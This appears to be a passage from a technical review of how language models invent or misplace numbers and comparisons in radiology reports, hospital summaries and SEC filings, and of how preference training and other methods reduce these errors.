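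Suppose the rejected report reads "Consolidation has worsened. There is no pleural effusion", and the preferred one reads "Consolidation is present. There is no pleural effusion". Partway through training, the log ratios for the first and second sentences are +0.5 and +0.2 in the preferred report, and −1.0 and −0.4 in the rejected one. With γ at 1, the gap between the two reports' scores is 0.7 + 1.4 = 2.1. With γ at 0, only the first sentences count, and the gap is 0.5 + 1.0 = 1.5.

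The extra 0.6 comes from the sentence about the effusion, which is identical in both reports. Its ratios differ only because different text precedes it in each report. Standard DPO therefore partly rewards the model for making a harmless sentence less likely after a comparison. If the shared sentence had come first, its ratios would have been equal and cancelled, so the weighting matters less than one might expect.

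### Fewer comparisons after DPO

Banerjee and colleagues tested five versions of the model on 1,383 studies (a study is one examination with its images). They counted the lines that seemed to refer to an earlier examination.

| Version | Such lines per report | Reports with at least one |
|---|---|---|
| Before further training | 1.34 | 52% |
| Supervised fine-tuning on the edited reports | 1.28 | 56% |
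| DPO, γ = 1 | 0.42 | 27% |
| DPO, γ = 0.5 | 0.28 | 21% |
| DPO, γ = 0 | 0.39 | 25% |

DPO cut the number of these lines by a factor of 3.2 to 4.8. This is good evidence that preference training can reduce invented changes when the pairs differ on exactly that point. However, at least a fifth of the reports still contained a suspect line.

The supervised comparison is harder to interpret. Banerjee and colleagues conclude from it that exposure to edited reports isn't enough and that the DPO loss itself is necessary, but GPT-4 removed only about 60% of the references from those reports. The team estimates that the number of lines with a reference in the training reports fell from 58,512 to 23,169. Nearly half of the remaining references were in lines that GPT-4 had labelled as free of comparisons. It missed the others when rewriting. For example, it removed "compared to prior chest radiograph"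 from a sentence but kept "increased opacity".

That leaves 1.17 such lines per edited report. The supervised model wrote 1.28, so it may have just imitated the edited reports. DPO could push the number lower because the rejected originals had 2.95 such lines per report. It did the same with section headings in Geng and colleagues' experiment. This experiment can't rule out that supervised fine-tuning on properly cleaned reports would also have worked.

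### How reliable is a keyword count?

Banerjee and colleagues counted a line as a comparison if it contained any of 43 word fragments, including "new", "stable", "increase", "change" and "lower". This search also picks up "right lower lobe", which is a part of the lung. To check the count, a radiologist or radiology resident read 165 generated reports. The two counts matched in 135 reports. The search count was higher in 22 and lower in 8, and it averaged 0.76 lines per report, compared with the reader's 0.63.

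Overcounting of this size can't explain a threefold drop. The readers' counts also fell, from 0.97 lines per report to between 0.30 and 0.52 after DPO. This suggests that the model didn't just switch to phrases missing from the list, which would be a more serious problem than overcounting. The readers' counts fell less than the keyword counts, but that could be chance in such a small sample.

Word rules can also miss comparisons. In *Standardizing Longitudinal Chest X-ray Report Evaluation via Large Language Model Annotation*, Wang, Figueredo and colleagues (2026) tested an established set of rule-based labels on 1,975 sentences from radiologists' reports. When the rules marked a sentence as a comparison, they were right 98.5% of the time, but they missed 29% of comparisons. Llama-3.3-70B, a larger open language model, missed only 3% and was right 91% of the time when it marked one. Some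 wording is ambiguous even to a careful reader. "Increased" may mean more than last time or more than normal, and Wang and colleagues note that settling these cases can require the patient's earlier reports.

A mention of an earlier scan is not always invented. When a report had a "comparison" section naming the earlier examinations the radiologist consulted, Banerjee and colleagues included it in the prompt. The prompt could then indicate that an earlier scan existed, but not necessarily what it showed. Mentioning the scan would be supported, but a claim that a finding had "worsened" usually would not be. *CCD* (2025) describes a similar problem, in which the clinical text supplied with a single frontal image mentions earlier X-rays and a side view that the model does not have.

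### Major errors in 33 studies

The same readers judged whether each report differed from the radiologist's original in a way likely to affect the patient's care. They did not know which version had written which report. Banerjee and colleagues give the results as percentages of 33 studies, which correspond to these counts:

| Version | Reports that refer to an earlier examination | Reports with a major error |
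|---|---|---|
| Before further training | 11 of 33 (33%) | 21 of 33 (64%) |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 15 of 33 (45%) | 20 of 33 (61%) |
| DPO, γ = 1 | 8 of 33 (24%) | 21 of 33 (64%) |
| DPO, γ = 0.5 | 6 of 33 (18%) | 28 of 33 (85%) |
| DPO, γ = 0 | 6 of 33 (18%) | 23 of 33 (70%) |

A sample of 33 is large enough to show that major errors were common, but too small to tell us much about modest changes. The 95% confidence interval for 21 of 33 runs from roughly 47% to 78%. The identical counts before and after standard DPO are therefore compatible with a real rise or fall of ten percentage points, and the two additional errors at γ = 0 could easily be due to chance.

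The seven additional errors at γ = 0.5 are more worrying. All versions described the same 33 studies, so whether the gap is statistically significant depends on how many reports got worse and how many got better, which the team does not report. If eight got worse and one got better, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 4% of the time. With ten and three, it would occur about 9% of the time. On the full test set, this version's RadGraph-F1, which measures how well the clinical findings in a report match those in the reference, also fell significantly, from 0.200 to 0.175. The version with the fewest invented comparisons was therefore probably less accurate in other respects.

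Standard DPO seems to have reduced invented comparisons with prior scans and left other errors about as common. That could make the remaining errors harder to notice. A radiologist who reads "increased since the prior study" about a patient with no prior study knows at once that the draft is unreliable. After DPO this warning appears less often, while major errors may be just as common. Nobody seems to have tested whether readers then trust the drafts more.

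Supervised fine-tuning is the clearest example of scores rising while the errors persist. It raised RadGraph-F1 from 0.200 to 0.260 and gave the best result on a metric designed to match radiologists' opinions. But it hardly changed the number of invented comparisons, and the readers found major errors in 20 reports instead of 21.

### Suppressing comparisons or learning when to make them

A model that never mentions change is safe when it has only one image, but it is poor at follow-up, where doctors often want to know what has changed. *Suppressing Prior-Comparison Hallucinations in Radiology Report Generation via Semantically Decoupled Latent Steering* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) makes this objection to deleting comparisons from training data. The objection also applies to Banerjee and colleagues' pairs, because the preferred text always leaves the comparison out.

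Li and colleagues instead steer the model away from references to the past as it writes. They run pairs of reports with and without such references through the model, and use the differences in its internal activations to compute a direction associated with them. During generation, they push the activations the opposite way. Users could switch this off when they have an earlier scan.

The results are mixed. On MIMIC-CXR images, a classifier's average score for historical content in reports by BiomedGPT, a medical image-and-text model, fell from 0.237 to 0.189, but the share of words belonging to comparison phrases barely changed, from 0.81% to 0.79%. On images from another collection, the classifier's score fell by 31% while the share of such words rose from 15.8% to 17.2%. Because these two measures of the same error moved in opposite directions, it isn't clear that the error became rarer.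 The method had no effect on a second model, LLaVA-Med. That model used almost no comparison phrases to begin with, so there was little to remove, though Li and colleagues attribute the result to its architecture.

Kang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Structured Radiology Report Generation with Rich Clinical Context*, instead supplied the missing input during training. They fine-tuned one copy of MedGemma-4B, a small medical model from Google, on single images, and another on images plus any available context, including other views, the reason for the scan, and up to two earlier studies. They then tested both copies without this context and searched their reports for 33 words and phrases about change.

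| Part of the report | Trained on single images | Trained with context |
|---|---|---|
| Findings (detailed observations) | 611 of 2,668 (22.9%) | 285 of 2,668 (10.7%) |
| Impression (short conclusion) | 1,734 of 3,955 (43.8%) | 1,021 of 3,955 (25.8%) |

This was supervised fine-tuning without preference pairs, which weakens the claim that only a preference loss can suppress invented comparisons. A likely explanation is that "worsened" now often appeared in training alongside the earlier study that justified it, so the model could learn when to use the word. But Kang and colleagues added several kinds of context at once, so the earlier studies may not account for all of the improvement. A quarter of the impressions still contained a suspect word.

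### When the model has the earlier scan

A model given the earlier scan may still fail to use it. *TRACE* (2026) describes a model that received both images but was not trained to mark where each finding lies. It answered "stable" for every case and was right 43.8% of the time, the same score as a version that saw only the current image.

Reversing the order of the scans is a good test of this, because an improvement should then become a deterioration. In *CheXthought* (2026), MedGemma 1.5 described the change correctly in 59% of cases with the scans in the right order, but in only 24% with the order reversed. That pattern would arise if the model often gave the same answer whichever scan came first. A specialist model from the same paper scored 95% with the right order and 87% with the order reversed. *Temporal Inversion for Learning Interval Change in Chest X-Rays* (2026) uses reversed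 pairs for training as well as testing, and reports better classification of change across several existing models.

General models also make mistakes when given both scans. *TemMed-Bench* (2025) includes a case in which hazy areas at the base of both lungs had not changed. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini answered correctly, but GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash and several others reported a change. Differences in exposure and breathing between the two images may have misled them. More recent models seem to catch obvious changes at least some of the time. In one case from the *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report* (2026), a developer's account of its own radiology model, both that model and GPT-5.4 correctly described a worsening lung. Claude Opus 4.7 missed a large collection of fluid and reported two catheters that weren't there, though one case isn't enough to rank the models.

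The best large evaluation by radiologists is of MAIRA-X, a model from Microsoft and the Mayo Clinic that uses the earlier image and report where available. In *A Multimodal AI Assistant for Longitudinal Chest X-Ray Reporting*, Sharma, Reynolds and colleagues (2025) had three radiologists review the reports for each of 561 studies. The reviewers found critical errors in 4.6% of the model's reports and 3.0% of those written by radiologists. The model's rate is far below the one in Banerjee and colleagues' sample, but the patients, the reviewers and the definition of a serious error all differed. Sharma and colleagues do not count false comparisons separately. Their reviewers also disagreed a good deal: more than 80% of the errors and omissions were flagged by only one of the three.

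Measured change remains difficult for models to describe. *A Vision-language Framework for Comparative Reasoning in Radiology* (2026) reports that a model built to compare scans had only a small advantage over other medical models in describing changes in lesion size on CT scans. Describing these changes is the part of the task closest to a numerical trajectory such as "from 12 to 15 mm".

As of late 2026, researchers have several ways to reduce invented comparisons but no general solution. Xiang, Chen and colleagues wrote in *CPVB-RG* (October 2026) that most report-writing systems either leave out earlier scans or combine them with the new one without separating what changed from what stayed the same. Common tests can also miss invented comparisons. The test in the *MedGemma 1.5 Technical Report* (2026) supplies two scans and asks whether a condition improved, stayed stable or worsened,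 so a model never has the chance to answer that it cannot tell. There seems to be no published count of how often the strongest general models of 2026 invent a comparison when they receive only one image.

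## Hospital summaries: how often numbers go wrong and what detector-guided training changes

Hospitals use language models to summarize whole visits and admissions, where one text can contain doses, laboratory values, dates and trends. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a checklist for reporting studies of medical summarization, gives published error rates for such summaries ranging from 1.47% to 61.6%. Much of this variation comes from how researchers count errors, and few of them count wrong numbers separately. A 2026 method that builds preference pairs from automatically detected errors roughly halved the total number of errors. However, the model's summaries had no "unsupported number" errors even before training, so the experiment can't show whether the method removes invented values.

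### Rates per sentence, per summary and per statement

The 1.47% comes from Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025), in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*. They had a language model write notes from transcripts of 25 mock primary care consultations, once with each of 18 combinations of prompt and workflow. Two clinicians checked every sentence of the 450 notes. Of 12,999 sentences, 191 contained something the transcript did not support, and 84 of these could have changed the patient's diagnosis or treatment.

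In *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*, Williams, Bains and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 summarize real notes from 100 visits to a San Francisco emergency department, with instructions to add nothing that was not in the note. Even so, 42% of GPT-4's summaries and 64% of GPT-3.5's contained at least one hallucination.

In a 2026 preprint, Bodanki and colleagues evaluated a summarizing tool built into Epic, a widely used hospital record system, across seven hospitals. According to Yesil Science's *Hospital AI Tool Hallucinates Twelve Percent of Time* (2026), an automated detector split 671 of the tool's summaries into 40,452 small factual statements and flagged 11.79% of them as hallucinated.

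These rates are easier to compare when converted to hallucinations per document.

| Evaluation | Unit behind the reported rate | Reported rate | Hallucinations per document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mock consultations | Sentence | 1.47% | 0.42 |
| Emergency visits, GPT-4 | Whole summary | 42% | 0.48 |
| Epic tool | Small factual statement | 11.79% | About 7 |

The rates of 1.47% and 42% therefore correspond to roughly the same number of errors per document. The Epic tool's rate remains about 15 times higher. Its task was harder because it summarized a hospital stay with many notes and drew on only 5.8% of them on average. The detector may also have raised false alarms. Its labels differed from physicians' on about 3% of statements in a check of five summaries. If all of those differences were false alarms, the true rate would be nearer 9%, which is still about five errors per summary.

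Error rates also depend on what counts as an error. Williams and colleagues counted standard advice, such as when to return to the emergency department, as a hallucination if the note did not contain it. Another 15 of GPT-4's 48 hallucinations were guesses at words that a privacy filter had removed from the note, like the guessed number of alcoholic drinks in the rephrased MIMIC notes. When the researchers excluded errors involving redactions, invented follow-up instructions and return advice, the share of GPT-4 summaries without any error rose from 33% to 47%.

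A more recent pilot at Stanford found little made-up content. Over ten weeks, 11 hospital doctors received draft summaries from a system based on Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to TechTarget. epocrates gives the rates as 25% for missing information, 20% for factual mistakes and 2% for made-up content, but doesn't say what they are percentages of. The factual mistakes could include wrong doses.

### Few counts of wrong numbers

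None of these evaluations reports what share of the errors involved numbers, doses, dates or trends. Asgari and colleagues sorted the errors they found into fabrications (82), wrongly stated negatives (56), contextual errors (33) and unsupported causes (20). The fabrications presumably include any invented earlier values, along with non-numerical inventions such as symptoms.

Williams and colleagues called an error a hallucination if the note lacked the correct value, and an inaccuracy if the note contained or contradicted it. An invented earlier value would usually be a hallucination, and a misattributed value an inaccuracy. Their list of GPT-4's errors has no category for wrong numbers of either kind, and none of the printed examples involves one. If none of the 100 summaries contained an invented earlier value, the true rate could still be as high as 3%. Each summary also covered a single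 note from a short visit, which gives fewer chances to describe a change than a week in intensive care.

The clearest count of invented numbers comes from an older experiment on finding scores in notes. In *Evaluating Large Language Models in extracting cognitive exam dates and scores*, Zhang, Jethani and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4 and LLaMA-2, an open model with 70 billion parameters, for the results of two dementia tests. They analysed the models' errors on one of these, the Mini-Mental State Examination (scored out of 30), in notes that two reviewers had checked.

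| Error | GPT-4 | LLaMA-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Invented score | 3 | 27 |
| Score from a different test | 17 | 19 |
| Wrong date | 19 | 23 |

GPT-4 invented far fewer scores than LLaMA-2, but it attached real scores to the wrong test or date almost as often (36 cases against 42). The comparison probably makes GPT-4 look better than it is. *Generative large language models in the clinical management of Alzheimer’s disease* (Adiniaev, Omar and colleagues, 2026) notes that the reviewers produced the reference answers by correcting GPT-4's own output.

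The same experiment is one of the few to measure how often a model returns a number when the record has none. Of 710 notes, 115 contained no score for this test. GPT-4 returned one for 39 of them (34%), and LLaMA-2 for 49 (43%). Many of these were probably scores from other tests. Zhang and colleagues report "true negative rates" of 98.7% for GPT-4 and 60.0% for LLaMA-2, but they divide the correct blanks by all the blanks each model left. The usual calculation divides them by all the notes without a score, which gives 66% and 57%, a much smaller gap.

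A stronger model may therefore stop inventing numbers sooner than it stops misplacing them, though not always. In the San Francisco summaries, inaccuracies fell from 36% of summaries with GPT-3.5 to 10% with GPT-4, a steeper drop than for hallucinations.

One practical remedy is to let the model mark missing information as unknown. Asgari and colleagues revised a prompt to tell the model to write "unknown" for the status of a medical problem if the transcript did not mention it, and major hallucinations fell from 4 to 1 across 25 notes. The counts are small, and the revision also changed the format and style. Extracting a list of facts before writing the note produced 25 major hallucinations.

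### Long histories

Summaries of long hospital stays should be the best place to look for invented trajectories, because the model has to describe change over days. Kruse, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models with Temporal Reasoning for Longitudinal Clinical Summarization and Prediction*, tested five open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters on MIMIC-III stays of more than three days. They converted charts and laboratory results into timestamped sentences and asked the models for discharge summaries and daily assessments. One of the models was the version of Mistral-7B used in the ventilator study.

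Kruse and colleagues scored the output by its overlap with doctors' text and did not count wrong values. When they shuffled the order of the measurements in one test, the scores were slightly higher than with the correct order. They suggest this is because patients change little in the last day before discharge. It may also be because getting a trend wrong barely lowers the score, since a summary with "rose" in place of "fell" still shares nearly all its words with the doctor's text.

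Having the model first list the main events, with instructions to pay attention to numerical values and how they changed over time, did not improve the scores. An emergency physician who reviewed ten pairs of summaries by Qwen2.5-7B found that the model kept diagnoses that doctors had since ruled out. That is an error about time, but the study doesn't establish how often the models got a numerical trajectory wrong.

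### Training on a detector's corrections

Seethakantha, Thai and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Detection-Guided Preference Optimization for Clinical Summarization*, used detected errors to build preference pairs. Their models rewrote the hospital course, a technical account of a patient's stay, as one plain-language paragraph for the patient. The records came from MIMIC-IV, and the main model was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The method has four steps:

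1. The model drafts a summary.
2. A detector marks words in the draft that the record doesn't seem to support.
3. The model receives the record and the marked draft, and removes or corrects the marked parts. Detection and revision repeat until the detector finds nothing more or the process reaches a fixed limit.
4. The revised summary becomes the preferred text and the first draft becomes the rejected one. DPO then trains the model on these pairs, so that it can write a better summary without the detector.

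The team tried two detectors. MedCAT, an existing program, links medical terms in the record and the summary to standard vocabularies and flags those without a match. The other is a language model prompted with a guideline for human annotators. The guideline has a category for unsupported numbers, and in one of its examples, a summary gives a new pacemaker rate of 50 although the record contains no such rate.

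The prompted detector should flag the 50, and the model could then write only that the rate went up. The resulting pair would directly teach the model to leave out unsupported numbers, which the ventilator study's pairs rarely did. MedCAT would probably miss the error, because it compares medical concepts and "pacemaker" appears in both texts. Yet the best of the team's trained models was trained on pairs based on MedCAT.

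Clinicians who did not know which version had written each summary then counted the errors.

| Version of Llama-3.1-8B | All errors | Unsupported number | Unsupported time | Unsupported medication | Contradicted fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only (zero-shot) | 29 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 8 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 57 | 0 | 3 | 8 | 7 |
| Revision without a detector | 31 | 3 | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| Revision with MedCAT | 25 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
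| Revision with the prompted detector | 22 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| DPO on MedCAT pairs | 15 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 8 |

DPO reduced the total from 29 errors to 15. The sample was small, and the quality scores are consistent with 20 summaries per version, each rated by two clinicians. If the errors were independent, a split as uneven as 29 and 15 would occur by chance about 5% of the time. For two smaller models, a single clinician counted the errors, which fell from 26 to 13 with Llama-3.2-3B and from 15 to 13 with Gemma-3-4B.

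It is unsurprising that the count of unsupported numbers was zero before training. The prompt asked for a short paragraph without jargon, so the summaries probably contained few measurements. The category is also narrow, because the guideline puts unsupported doses under medication and unsupported dates and durations under time. If the record has a pacemaker rate of 40 and the summary has 50, the error counts as a contradicted fact. An invented earlier value such as "from 60%" would normally count as an unsupported number, but DPO could not lower that count because it was already zero.

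Revision introduced one to three unsupported numbers, depending on the detector. This may be because the revision prompt included instructions to add important information missing from the draft and to check items such as vital signs and laboratory findings. The prompt also required values to match the record exactly, but each added figure was another chance for error. If revised summaries in the training data had the same problem, some preferred texts contained an unsupported number that the rejected text lacked. The trained model's summaries contained no unsupported numbers, so any effect on training was too small to appear in this test.

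DPO did not reduce contradicted facts, the more worrying category. The trained model contradicted the record eight times, as often as before, while all other errors fell from 21 to 7. Contradictions therefore rose from 28% of its errors to 53%. Revision with MedCAT had reduced them to one, but this improvement did not carry over to the trained model. Perhaps DPO more easily teaches a general habit, such as leaving out procedures the record doesn't mention, than how to copy each fact correctly. Seethakantha and colleagues do not report how many of the eight contradictions involved numbers.

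This is good evidence that preference training can remove unsupported content while improving quality. The clinicians' score for consistency with the record rose from 4.08 to 4.40 out of 5, and coherence and relevance also rose. Supervised fine-tuning on clinicians' own discharge instructions raised fluency from 4.05 to 4.53, but the number of errors nearly doubled. As with the chest X-ray reports, the training texts contained details that the model's input lacked.

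Higher fluency did not mean greater accuracy for a stronger model either. GPT-5 had the highest fluency score, 4.73, but its summaries contained 36 errors, more than those of the untrained 8-billion-parameter model. The team does not break down GPT-5's errors by type. A pilot at NYU Langone suggests that polished drafts can also receive less correction. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *How NYU Langone is combating ‘automation bias’*, junior doctors edited AI-written summaries less than physician-written ones, although senior doctors found more inaccuracies in the AI-written summaries.

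### Can clinical inference justify an earlier value?

*Beyond Literal Summarization* (Vachhani, Shrisvastava and colleagues, 2026) argues that strict error counts are misleading for SOAP notes, because a good clinical note goes beyond what the patient and doctor said. SOAP notes record the patient's account, the findings, the doctor's assessment and the plan. The researchers generated notes from 100 consultation transcripts and had a language model judge each claim. When the judge accepted only claims stated explicitly in the transcript, it marked 35.2% as hallucinated. When it could accept reasonable medical inferences and look up medical terms, the rate fell to 9.1%, close to the 10.4% found by human annotators.

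In Vachhani and colleagues' main example, a patient has burning stomach pain after meals and has taken ibuprofen daily for six months. The doctor orders a test for ulcer-causing bacteria but never names peptic ulcer disease. A note that lists the disease under "Assessment" adds something the doctor didn't say, but most clinicians would want it there. Vachhani and colleagues warn that penalizing such claims in training could suppress useful reasoning. This objection is convincing for diagnoses and medical synonyms. However, the lenient judge and the human annotators may have flagged different claims, even though their average rates were similar.

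Under Vachhani and colleagues' rules, the judge must reject any specific medication, dose, frequency or duration without an equivalent in the transcript. An invented earlier infusion rate is a dose, so the judge would have to reject it. A ventilator's oxygen setting is less clearly on that list. If the record says only "weaned to 50%" and the summary says "from 60% to 50%", a lenient judge might accept the 60% as a reasonable inference.

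It would be wrong to do so. The pain and the ibuprofen are evidence for an ulcer in this patient, and a reader can weigh them and disagree, but "weaned to 50%" gives no reason to pick 60% over any other higher setting. Readers also know that an assessment is a judgement, but they assume that a nurse or machine recorded any earlier setting in the note.

The sample note in *Beyond Literal Summarization* contains an error of this kind. The patient says he smoked for about fifteen years, and the note records "a 15 pack-year history". Pack-years are the number of packs smoked per day multiplied by the number of years, and nobody in the transcript mentions how much he smoked. The figure is right only if he smoked a pack a day. At two packs a day it would be 30, which is above the 20 pack-years that US guidelines have used as a threshold for lung cancer screening. The paper's table of judged claims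 from this consultation doesn't include the pack-year figure.

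## Company annual reports: wrong years, scales and labels

Companies print several years of results side by side, so their annual reports usually contain the earlier values that clinical notes often lack and models invent. In tests on these reports, models seldom make figures up. More often they take a real figure from the wrong year, mislabel it or get its scale wrong. None of the tests compares the same model before and after preference training, so they show only which errors remain in finished models.

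### Why the tables cause errors

A 10-K is the annual report that the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) requires public companies to file, and a 10-Q is the shorter quarterly version. Managers discuss the year's results in Item 7 of the 10-K. Across the 1,000 reports that Cao and colleagues collected, Item 7 averaged about 17,000 words and 480 numbers, and more than 60% of those numbers appeared only in tables.

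This constructed excerpt has the usual layout:

| (in thousands, except per-share amounts) | 2025 | 2024 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Net sales | 861,300 | 902,700 | 874,100 |
| Net income | 41,200 | 38,600 | 52,900 |
| Earnings per share | 1.03 | 0.97 | 1.32 |

A reader needs the note at the top, the column heading and the row label to know that 861,300 means $861.3 million in 2025. The note doesn't apply to the last row. A model processes the table as one long string of text, so in a large table the heading and the note can be far from the number.

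Misreading a table by one column can reverse a trend. The table shows that net sales fell from $902.7 million to $861.3 million in 2025. A model that reads one column too far to the right would use two other figures from the same row and report that net sales rose from $874.1 million to $902.7 million.

Scale notes can also apply to figures in ordinary sentences. One report that Cao and colleagues quote mentions a "$750,000 unsecured revolving credit facility", which means $750 million because the figure is in thousands.

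### Twenty reports checked by hand

Cao and colleagues had five commercial models from 2023 summarize Item 7 of company annual reports. Two did too poorly for further study. GPT-3.5, for instance, used no numbers in 831 of its 1,000 summaries. For the other three, the lead author traced the numbers in the summaries of 20 reports back to their sources. The paper gives only percentages, but they match the counts in brackets.

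| Error | Claude 2.0 | Claude 2.1 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number in the wrong context | 2.43% (6) | 1.59% (4) | 3.28% (4) |
| Fabricated number | 0.81% (2) | 0.79% (2) | 0 |
| Arithmetic error | 1.21% (3) | 0.40% (1) | 0 |
| Rounding error | 0.40% (1) | 1.19% (3) | 1.64% (2) |
| Stated total | 6.48% (16 of 247) | 3.97% (10 of 252) | 5.74% (7 of 122) |

The four types add up to the stated total only for Claude 2.1. They leave out four of Claude 2.0's errors and one of GPT-4's.

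Across the three models, 14 numbers were in the wrong context and only 4 were fabricated. Similarly, GPT-4 invented few dementia test scores but often attached real ones to the wrong test or date. The counts are too small to rank the models. GPT-4 made more errors per number than Claude 2.1 but fewer per summary (0.35 against 0.5), because it used about half as many numbers.

The printed example of a fabricated number is a comparison: "Net income for 2018 was $39 million, compared to $33 million in 2017." The lead author found no source for it in the annual report. Both figures are unsupported, whereas in the ventilator note the model added a false starting point to a real current setting. A reader would conclude that profit grew by 18%. If the lead author counted both figures, this sentence contains all of that model's fabricated numbers.

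Nobody else checked the annotations, and at least one looks wrong. One summary, printed as an example of a number in the wrong context, gives marketplace subscriptions as 89% of revenue in 2018. The report lists 89% for both 2018 and 2017, which supports the claim. Misplaced numbers would still outnumber fabricated ones unless at least ten of the 14 wrong-context cases were annotation errors like this.

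Cao and colleagues also tried a longer prompt that told the models to work step by step, not to fabricate numbers and to keep each number in its original context. This prompt reduced errors for GPT-4 but not for Claude 2.1. The comparison covered ten summaries per model, and GPT-4 would have made only three or four errors in that many at its usual rate.

### Filling in hidden numbers

In *FAITH*, Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2025) built a larger test that needs no hand-written answers. They hid one number in a sentence from a 10-K and asked a model to restore it from the report's tables and the neighbouring sentences. The reports came from 453 large US companies in the S&P 500.

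The test works only if the tables contain enough information to fill the blank. In a pilot with nine companies, financial experts judged 300 of 1,124 blanks answerable. For the main test, the researchers kept a blank only if GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro all labeled it answerable. Experts had agreed with 276 of 287 such labels in the pilot. However, the researchers then tested the same three models, and the filter may have removed blanks that one of them could not solve.

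The researchers sorted the blanks by the reasoning they require. Some need only a direct lookup, which copies one cell. Others need a comparison of one measure across periods or categories, such as a year-on-year change. The rest require combining two or more measures. The table shows the percentage of blanks that the leading models filled correctly.

| Model | Pilot: lookup | Pilot: comparison | Main test: lookup | Main test: comparison |
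|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 96.2 | 93.1 | 97.0 | 82.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 96.7 | 91.4 | 91.8 | 94.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 93.9 | 87.9 | 91.1 | 90.4 |

Claude Sonnet 4's score reportedly drops from 97.0% to 82.6% on comparisons, but the 82.6% is probably a misprint. The paper gives the model's overall score as 95.6%, yet with comparisons at 82.6%, even a perfect score on lookups would bring the average to only 95.0%. The overall score fits the model's separate scores for values (95.8%) and units (98.7%), so the true figure for comparisons is probably above 92%.

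The evidence that comparisons are harder is mixed. In the pilot, all 16 models did worse on comparisons than on lookups, and some of the smaller ones did far worse. Mistral-small-24B scored 77.8% on lookups and 29.3% on comparisons. In the main test, nine of the 16 did better on comparisons. The pilot is probably more reliable, because experts sorted its blanks, while the main test sorted them using the models' own descriptions of their reasoning. But the pilot had only 58 comparisons, so Claude's gap between lookups and comparisons there amounts to about two blanks.

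The test also covers less than a full restatement does. The prompt told the model to give a positive number, and a sentence such as "revenue increased by" already contains the direction, so the scores reflect the size of a change, not its direction. Almost three-quarters of the pilot's blanks were unanswerable, but the researchers kept only answerable ones, so the test can't show whether a model gives no answer or invents a figure when the value is missing.

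A model can do arithmetic correctly and still produce an unsupported number. In one example, an investment fund bought 90% of a venture that acquired a shopping center for $62.1 million, and the models had to fill in the price the fund paid. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 answered $55.9 million, which is 90% of $62.1 million, but the venture had borrowed part of the purchase price. Gemini 2.5 Pro found in a table that an 18.1% share of the debt was $7.2 million, which implies total debt of about $39.7 million. That left $22.4 million for the owners to pay, and 90% of that is $20.2 million, the figure in the report.

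### Lost thousands and millions

Scale errors were among the most important recurring mistakes that Zhang and colleagues found. A model finds the right cell but writes "$150" when the correct figure is $150 million. According to the paper, correcting these errors alone would raise the value accuracy of Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from 2024, from 37.0% to 57.7%.

The starting figure doesn't match the paper's results table. There, 37.0% is the model's overall score, which requires both the value and the unit to be right. Its value accuracy is 40.9%. The gain is therefore 17 or 21 percentage points, depending on which score the researchers meant. Either way, scale accounts for roughly 30% of the model's errors.

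Some of these errors may come from how the model formatted its answers rather than how it read the tables. Its score for units such as dollar and percent signs fell from 95.3% in the pilot to 42.5% in the main test, where its overall score was also lower than that of the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B. A model that had begun to answer with bare numbers would produce this pattern, but a missing "million" is still an error in a published summary.

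Small models still make many scale errors. Nandula (2026), in *Show Your Work*, tested ten open models with 7 to 21 billion parameters, released between 2024 and 2026, on 1,000 questions about recent 10-K and 10-Q filings. Each model had to give a number, its scale, the page it was on, and an exact quotation containing it. A program checked whether the quotation was on that page and included the number.

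The ten models gave 944 wrong answers that passed every check. Of these, 57% had the wrong scale or unit, 30% came from another period or column of the right line, and 13% were for the wrong item. Missing statements of units explain few of the scale and unit errors. Only 30 questions came from pages without such a statement, and excluding them lowers the share of these errors from 57% to 54%.

A model can quote the correct line of a report and still take its answer from the wrong column. When asked for Bank of America's net change in derivatives for the first nine months of 2025, Qwen3.5-9B, the most accurate of the ten models, correctly quoted the line "Net change in derivatives (1,496) 636 (2,874) 3,145", but answered −2,874 instead of 3,145. The quotation omits the column headings, so a reader can't tell from it which number belongs to which period.

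The models did worse on earlier periods than on current ones. On the main financial statements, they averaged about 79% for the current period and 67% for the previous one. A summary that gets the current figure right and the earlier one wrong shows a false trajectory, even though the report contains both correct figures.

Nandula then told the models which check an answer had failed and let them try again. This raised accuracy by up to 3.9 percentage points, but it never reduced the number of wrong answers that passed, and it clearly increased that number for four models. Some models had kept a wrong value and found a line that contained it. Correction had moved errors into a form that the check misses, which resembles one form of hiding, although no training was involved. Letting models reason at length before answering worked better. For gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, it cut the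 number of wrong answers that passed from 112 to 56.

### The strongest models of 2026

The best current models rarely mislabel numbers from ordinary financial statements. *NumTrace* (Zhu, White and colleagues, October 2026) tested three models that searched a fixed set of SEC filings and wrote short reports to answer questions. A program checked each number's digits separately from its meaning. The table shows how often the digits matched the source but the company, item, period or unit was wrong. These errors include correct arithmetic on the wrong inputs.

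| Type of filing | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial statements (10-K and 10-Q) | 1.8% (6 of 338) | 0.7% (2 of 280) | 5.4% (18 of 335) |
| Lists of investment holdings (Form 13F) | 18.2% (77 of 423) | 17.3% (67 of 387) | 34.3% (169 of 492) |

The low rates for financial statements may be partly due to how Zhu and colleagues prepared the text. Their software wrote each number next to its row label and column heading, which makes it harder to take a number from the wrong column.

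The remaining errors were of familiar kinds. For the end of fiscal 2026, DeepSeek's model listed the part of Microsoft's long-term debt that was due soon as $7,832 million, a figure from a first-quarter report. The correct figure was $9,227 million. In a table of executives' deferred pay at JPMorgan, Claude read a column in dollars as thousands of dollars and turned $542 into "$0.54 million".

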